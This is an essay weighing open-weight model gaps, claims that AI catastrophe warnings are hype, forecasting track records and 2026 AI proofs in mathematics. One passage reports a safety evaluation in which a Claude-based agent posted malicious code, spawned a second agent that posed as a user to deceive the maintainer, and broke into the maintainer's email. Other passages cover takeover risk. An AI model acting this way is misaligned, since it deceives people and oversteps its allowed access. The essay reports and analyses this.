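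The best open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has gone up and down over time. On the day each model's weights became public, it was 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

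Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Contamination may explain part of that difference. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the leading laboratories are probably further ahead than any of these figures suggests.

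Using a model that is a few months behind may matter little to a historian who wants to search an archive, but a lot to a company that competes on the hardest programming tasks. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up".

Researchers who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model has 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, which would require 19 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few university departments could spare that much equipment for one project.

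Most researchers can pay to use such a model over the internet instead. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which matches OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and is half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, a study that asks 10,000 questions, with 1,000 tokens in each question and each answer, would cost $120. This makes it cheap to test a model's behaviour, but it doesn't let anyone repeat the training to find out why the model behaves that way.

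Governments could pay for some of that work. Brookings describes plans for a National AI Research Resource, which would give American academics computing power and data and cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, less than a third of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. Canada's public computing service could meet only about 20% of academics' demand for graphics processors in the years before 2023. Programmes on this scale can support audits and medium-sized experiments, but not a public competitor to the largest companies.

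Whittaker objects in her thread that current proposals would extend the control of big technology companies instead of reducing it. This is a real risk if a public programme rents its computers from those companies. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in the best position to profit from AI because they rent out the computing power that other developers need. A government could avoid part of this problem by owning its data centres, though it would still have to buy the chips.

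The same dependence is central to *Open (For Business)*, in which David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Whittaker argued against relying on openness. They argued that releasing a model leaves power concentrated because the largest companies still control the computing power, data and routes to customers. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) summarises a harsher version of this criticism, in which openness becomes "open washing" that strengthens the leading firms while they draw on software and data that others have shared. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) draws on studies of how people use open models to reach a similar conclusion, that differences in computing power, data and expertise create hierarchies among open developers too.

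The late-2026 rankings support much of this. Moonshot and Amazon are both companies, and Amazon can earn money by renting computers to people who want to run Ergo. But "in place" is too strong if it means nothing has changed. Open models have spread the ability to use and study AI much more widely than the ability to create it. Moonshot's model gives customers an alternative to the leading American companies, and its release lets academics examine a system they could never have paid to build.

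Outsiders also depend on companies continuing to release their models. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses the term "infrastructural power" for control over what becomes open, when, and on what conditions. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and made it available for download on 4 November, but the company can keep its next model private.

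## Are warnings of AI catastrophe a form of hype?

Some of the companies with the most computing power also warn that their technology could be disastrous. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies in other industries don't talk like this. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report on its fear that its pickup trucks will burst into flames, and saying it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. He calls such announcements from AI companies "doom trolling".

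Many critics of hype think the warnings work as advertising, because saying that a product could end humanity implies that it is immensely powerful, which attracts investors. They also argue that legislators who worry about a future superintelligence have less time to deal with the faulty software that hospitals and police forces use now.

### Boosters and doomers

Bender and Hanna devote a chapter of *The AI Con* to this argument. They call people who promise an AI utopia "boosters" and people who predict an AI catastrophe "doomers", and describe them as "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups believe that AI is inevitable, will be powerful and act on its own, and will turn out well "if we play our cards right". They consider the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) repeat these passages in *What To Read To Stay Grounded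 Amidst AI Doomerism*, a newsletter they wrote because worried friends and relatives were asking them for reassurance. In it, they complain that policymakers who should know better are falling for "the narrative of Big Tech".

In an interview that Duran (2026) published as *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru says the warnings contain a coded message, which is roughly that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could.

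Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also written about the origins of these ideas. Their 2024 paper calls them the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual task, has roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. An idea's origins can explain its appeal, but they can't show that it is false. The paper's recommendation, which someone who fears an AI takeover could also support, doesn't depend on those origins. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which they can test for safety, instead of one that supposedly knows everything.

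The strongest version of the argument accepts that the people giving the warnings mean them. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, discusses Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said there was a high chance of AI causing human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, supported him and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Seymour doesn't doubt either man's sincerity. He asks why anyone would keep building something they consider so dangerous, and answers that "the risk is the justification": if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will.

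Fear of AI helped create two of the companies that now lead AI development, whether or not anyone meant the warnings as a sales technique. OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of that fear, as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. Dario Amodei, who had voiced similar fears, later left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

### Criti-hype

Seymour borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In a 2021 essay, Vinsel complained about critics who accepted boosters' predictions of extraordinary change from self-driving cars or genetic engineering but replaced the benefits with horrors.

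For example, many people blamed the 2016 votes for Brexit and Donald Trump on Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had used Facebook data to target voters. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who pointed out that this alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch", since advertisers want that kind of power over people. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who makes a similar point by joking about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell to investors.

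Vinsel was mainly criticising outsiders who believed companies' publicity. Seymour applies the term "criti-hype" to people inside the companies, who have seen the systems and may know things that the publicity leaves out. Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype also assumes that the claims it repeats are inflated, which is what they need to prove. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) has the same difficulty when it describes fear of AI as a moral panic that industry elites have cultivated. A moral panic is by definition out of proportion to the harm, and nobody can measure a harm that may lie in the future.

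Seymour does try to show that the claims are inflated. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, when researchers say that a model "wants" something, they are at best using a description that predicts its behaviour well in tests. He thinks the doomers mistake this description for a real cause that could produce new goals, such as staying switched on.

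But to justify a warning, a description mostly has to predict behaviour. A chess program has no desire to win, yet anyone who plays it should expect to lose. It remains uncertain how far such predictions hold outside the tests, and the thermostat comparison doesn't help answer that question.

### People who warn without a product

Geoffrey Hinton has no AI company to promote, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he and his colleagues had assumed for most of their careers that machines more intelligent than people would be good. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to control it.

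The main speaker was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

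Christiano does have a tie to the industry, since he had just joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. But following his advice would set OpenAI back a great deal. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months at least. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view.

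Bender and Hanna's description of doomers and boosters as two sides of the same coin doesn't fit him well. He doesn't treat AI's development as inevitable, since he is asking companies to stop part of it and hopes governments will slow the rest. The description fits Musk and the founders of OpenAI much better. A good deal of the argument about doomers comes from treating all these people as one group.

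People who warn of AI catastrophe can have an interest in doing so even if they have no product to sell. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, notes that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most, before his resignation made him famous. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* objects that reporters rarely mention who pays for research on AI catastrophe. It names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as the three main funders. All three, or their companies, also invested in Anthropic. Yet Freethink's complaint is nearly the opposite of Seymour's, since it accuses the doomers of trying to stop AI companies "by any means necessary". The same people can hardly be promoting the industry and trying to stop it at once, though different people may be doing each.

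The worry is also older than any of these companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. This history shows that today's companies didn't invent the fear to sell chatbots, but it doesn't refute Seymour's argument that an old and sincere fear now serves as a reason to invest.

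A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it, just as a company that sells flood insurance can be right that a river will flood. Their motive is a good reason to look at the evidence instead of taking their word, so the best thing Christiano offered in Toronto was probably an example. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the code was reasonable. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

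An outside institute ran that test, and the result embarrassed the company that made the model, so the test is hard to call advertising. But one deceptive agent is still far from the end of human control, and the percentages that Christiano and Hubinger give for things going that far are personal judgements. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. That justifies investigating the danger even if Christiano's figure is ten times too high, but it isn't a reason to believe the figure.

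### What the warnings have earned and cost

If warnings are a sales technique, they should bring in money. Anthropic warns more than most companies, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it has raised $141 billion. But its revenue and the quality of its models could also explain that investment. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company under Jensen Huang, who has publicly complained about predictions of doom, so a company doesn't need to frighten people to attract investors.

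Anthropic's filing allows a better test, because it shows how the company describes itself to potential investors. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Companies list risks mainly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something, so the length doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is using catastrophe as a selling point. The risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't known for warning of catastrophe, runs to 50,400 words.

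Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, read the filing closely and was disappointed that it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger "quite a lot", and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. If fear sold shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to use it in the filing. By his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't. So the power of AI is certainly part of the pitch to investors, but Anthropic seems to prefer that they not dwell on the danger.

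Customers may react differently from investors. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the industry to a company whose microwave ovens paralyse their owners and have a 2 to 25 percent chance of doing something much worse. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt, thinks scaring customers doesn't matter "when what you're selling is the fearsome power" of the product. Smith and Merchant may be thinking of different customers, since a manager who hopes to replace half the staff might be impressed by a technology that terrifies them.

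The drawbacks of these warnings for AI companies are easier to see. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the suit relies partly on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A company that issued such warnings as marketing would not want them used against it in a lawsuit.

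The link is weaker in other cases. The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so the incidents may have mattered more than the companies' statements. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The bill isn't law, and legislators have other reasons to worry about AI.

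Gebru replies in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that AI leaders market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She calls the result "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Strict licensing could indeed protect a rich company from smaller rivals that can't afford the paperwork. But talk of superintelligence hasn't stopped the trade commission from using an existing law that bans unfair and deceptive practices, which is the kind of liability Gebru says the companies want to avoid.

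Some versions of the claim about motive can't be proved wrong. In her interview with Duran, Gebru says that OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up the rhetoric because they were about to sell shares, and then that they were using it "as an excuse not to IPO". This explanation fits whether or not the companies sell shares, so neither outcome would count against it. Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks after the interview.

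Companies probably benefit when people believe their products are powerful, but lose something when people believe they are dangerous. Serazio's title in Fortune, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), claims only that a warning can also work as a pitch, which is quite plausible. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that companies give warnings to help sell their products.

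### Does fear of the future displace concern about the present?

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that the industry's new money could steer regulators towards hypothetical dangers (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). "We need our regulators paying attention to the real harms", she said, listing harms to the environment, workers, education and health care.

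In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether ordinary people are distracted in this way. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely or serious various outcomes were.

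Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points. People in all the groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that three or four should look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop.

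This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But the participants read five headlines once, and years of headlines might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. Bender's complaint is about regulators, whom the experiments didn't study. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding and the choice of experts. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI neglect documented harms.

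*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at politics more directly. It splits the distraction argument into two claims: that talk of existential risk makes politicians concentrate on future systems, and that this concentration takes attention away from present harms. The paper finds little support for either. It notes that attention to some present harms has grown alongside talk of extinction, perhaps because thinking about a very large risk leads people to consider the many ways it could come about. This evidence is only suggestive, because attention to every aspect of AI has grown since ChatGPT, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

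Bender and Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to mocking a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on "The Existential Threat of AI". Sanders had already been campaigning about AI and jobs, and he seems to have added existential risk to that concern. *Jacobin* also published the opposite view eight days before Seymour's essay. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely counts both severe disruption of the labour market and security dangers among AI's existential risks, and argues that managing them means taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry. Bender, Hanna and Gebru also want to take on that power, because of what the industry is already doing.

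## Whose predictions about AI have held up?

Many predictions about AI can now be checked, although nobody can yet check whether it will escape human control. The table quotes several from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who expected AI to advance quickly, and from Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who doubted what language models could do. These are well-known claims and not a random sample, so they can't show which side is more accurate overall.

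| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2016 | In about two years, an owner in Los Angeles could summon a Tesla from New York | Wrong |
| Hinton, November 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", or perhaps ten | Partly right about reading images, wrong about the job |
| Musk, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Wrong |
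| LeCun, January 2022 | A language model is "never gonna learn" that pushing a table moves the object on it | Wrong within about a year |
| Marcus, March 2024 | No massive advance in 2024, and "no robust solution to hallucinations" | Mostly right |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year", or within two years | Wrong |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No artificial general intelligence in 2025, and AI agents far from reliable | Right |
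| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve | Wrong for the industry, much closer at Anthropic |

### Radiologists, robotaxis and code

Hinton was speaking at a conference in Toronto, where he also said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He had a point about the technology. In a 2020 study by Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google, a program read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists did. But hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (May 2025), Steve Lohr of the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

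A Swedish trial gives a good picture of what AI does in radiology now. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly split into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. The radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work, according to ecancer (January 2026).

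A radiologist read every scan in the trial, so the results can't show whether software alone now does better than a radiologist. They do show that a hospital that followed Hinton's 2016 advice would have ended up with too few radiologists.

Musk's forecasts are harder to defend, because he repeated them after they failed and was selling the product at the time. Tesla had offered customers a "Full Self-Driving" option since 2016. It had no robotaxis in 2020, and when it began charging for rides in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. Driverless taxis did arrive roughly when Musk said they would, but from Waymo, a sister company of Google, which opened a service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 with only a few hundred cars.

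Amodei's prediction is the hardest of the three to judge. In October 2025 he said that it had come true on many teams at Anthropic and at some companies that worked with Anthropic. But his original prediction wasn't limited to those groups, and it was plainly wrong for programmers in general that autumn. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so for those companies he was wrong mainly about the date.

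### Does more code mean more software?

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its usefulness. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (July 2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had saved them 20%.

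That last result is probably the trial's most durable finding, and it should worry anyone who relies on users' impressions. The slowdown is out of date. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that tasks took programmers from the first trial 18% less time with newer tools, with a range of 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought both figures probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. Critics who still cite the 19% slowdown as a finding about current AI are relying on outdated evidence, as are people who cite old successes.

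Larger studies find a gap between activity and results. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Both figures can be true if writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it is 35% of the work, and the rest is design, testing, review and talking to customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 0.65 + 0.35/2.8 = 0.775 of the original time. The same team can then produce 1/0.775, or about 1.29, times as many releases. This illustration is not the researchers' own model, and some of the extra code may have been unnecessary.

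*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. That counts against the idea that the extra code is mostly bad. But developers who must meet a target for the number of changes can split their work into smaller ones, so the doubling is weaker evidence of higher output than it looks.

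### Marcus's bets

Marcus has been more willing than most critics to put money on his views. In May 2022, after Musk wrote that he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet and named five things AI would still be unable to do by then:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
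- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would have won if AI managed any three of the tasks. He didn't accept, and he also ignored Marcus's offer to bet a million dollars against Musk's April 2024 forecast, a bet Marcus would have won.

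Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, took a bet with Marcus in December 2024. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even. He accepted them even though the tasks include producing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

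His yearly predictions have a good record, partly because he mostly predicted that something dramatic would not happen within twelve months, and such predictions are usually right. The most doubtful is "no massive advance" in 2024, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. In December 2024 he made a less obvious prediction, also correct, that methods that depend on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields.

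### Claims that language models could never do something

Other sceptical claims had no date because they were about what language models can do in principle. On Lex Fridman's podcast, LeCun argued that no text explains why an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. By early 2023 ChatGPT, which at that time had learned only from text, could explain this. LeCun had wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what some text states outright.

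The evidence behind such claims was often sound when researchers gathered it. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati wrote that nothing he had read or tested gave him "any compelling reason to believe" that these models reason in the normal sense. He was careful to describe the evidence without predicting the future, but many people who cited such work treated its findings as permanent limits.

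In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that developers were on course to build "yes-men on servers" that answer questions well but never ask the unexpected ones that lead to breakthroughs. Eighteen months later, AI systems were answering questions that no human had managed to answer.

### The mathematics of 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the change in mathematicians' attitudes to July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Mathematicians who had thought the models too error-prone began to try them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of seven problems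 that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

On 6 October, OpenAI released its 372 results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximate method is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She called the paper "horribly written", with irrelevant citations, and said that its central construction was "completely new" and "bizarre". Haphazardly recombining earlier papers is unlikely to have produced that construction.

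The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, there would be about 78,628 primes below a million. The actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate, for numbers up to n, never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

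The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

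Before those checks, Aaronson (2026) noted in the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that bugs in Lean had once let people prove that 0 = 1. But he wrote that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be withdrawn, while several without one had. Two of the checkers used in the later verification also come with proofs that they can't accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

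The proof also counts against one of Marcus's five predictions from 2022. Alpöge's code builds directly only on Mathlib, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so Claude and Alpöge had to put a great deal of published mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Marcus wrote "arbitrary proofs", which is a higher standard, but few people would now bet that he will be right.

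Hardly anyone, whether sceptical of AI or not, expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. The forecasting site Metaculus had expected one around 2035, and as recently as July its estimate had been in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude itself, when asked about a similar attempt over 40 days, gave a 0.05% chance of success. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that Terence Tao had suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of the year.

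In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tested whether AI companies had solved only a few famous problems that happened to suit their models, by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general statements, made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

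These numbers are the strongest evidence against anyone who said that language models can't reason or produce anything new, but they don't show that AI can solve whatever mathematicians give it. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of its 372 results, or about 234, which is about 6% of the 4,000 problems it had tried. Three of the proofs were withdrawn within days and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

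### What the mathematicians contributed

Alpöge contributed much more than the question. In his account, which Mowshowitz quotes, he thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and he found the right setting for trying them on the real one. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is a step where the argument needed a substitute for a tool that exists for a related problem but not for whole numbers. Claude suggested a chain of constructions whose length grows with the square root of the range of numbers. He said this would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

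The work also built on other people's work. Alpöge's timeline begins with one of OpenAI's results from 6 October and ends on 16 November. Mathlib contains over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people spent years writing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his own favourite technique, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two quite unrelated problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he was stunned.

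OpenAI seems to have needed less human guidance than Alpöge, who worked with Claude for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts, so outsiders can't fully check this. People posed the problems in both cases, so Wolf's complaint that AI does not ask new questions has held up better than the claim that it can't answer them.

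### How critics responded

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people had misread it. He wrote that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that the proof relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared it to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

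Marcus is right about Alpöge's role, and his point about checking is the best in the piece. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models behind the 2026 proofs come from the same families that write software and answer tax questions. Human guidance also can't explain the Unique Games proof if it came from a single prompt, as most of OpenAI's October results reportedly did. Marcus can count Lean, like code interpreters, as a symbolic tool that supports his view, but the language model still has to find the proof.

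The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. Alpöge himself reported that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so nobody has a proof by that standard yet. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will take years. But the philosophers' objection is about the value of the proof, and it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

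A proof that people can read is easier to learn from but can be much harder to trust. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page attempted proof by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo himself considered it far from ready.

Others object that companies should not have done this work. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that anyone may solve open problems, and that the association had given no reason why the public would be better off if companies held back. He has the better argument on this narrow question, though he also wants mathematicians to press the companies about safety.

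The mathematical results change little for some critics, because their case never depended on what the systems can do. In August 2026, after the Erdős result but before the larger ones, Bender and Muldowney (2026) still called language models "synthetic text extruding machines" in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*. They criticize problems they see in the systems as a whole and in the companies behind them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't answer that criticism, but it does make "synthetic text extruding machines" a strange description of what the models now do.

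### Easy questions, asked twice

The same models still fail at things most people find simple. Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people. They started from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

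A fall of that size can come from small, scattered errors. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five tries in a row right 86% of the time. But someone who lets an agent carry out hundreds of steps unsupervised depends on consistency. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide a model's worst performance by measuring its best. Marcus has complained about this unreliability for years, and the evidence still supports him on this point, although the failures are now much rarer and mostly involve images.

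### Institutions as the bottleneck

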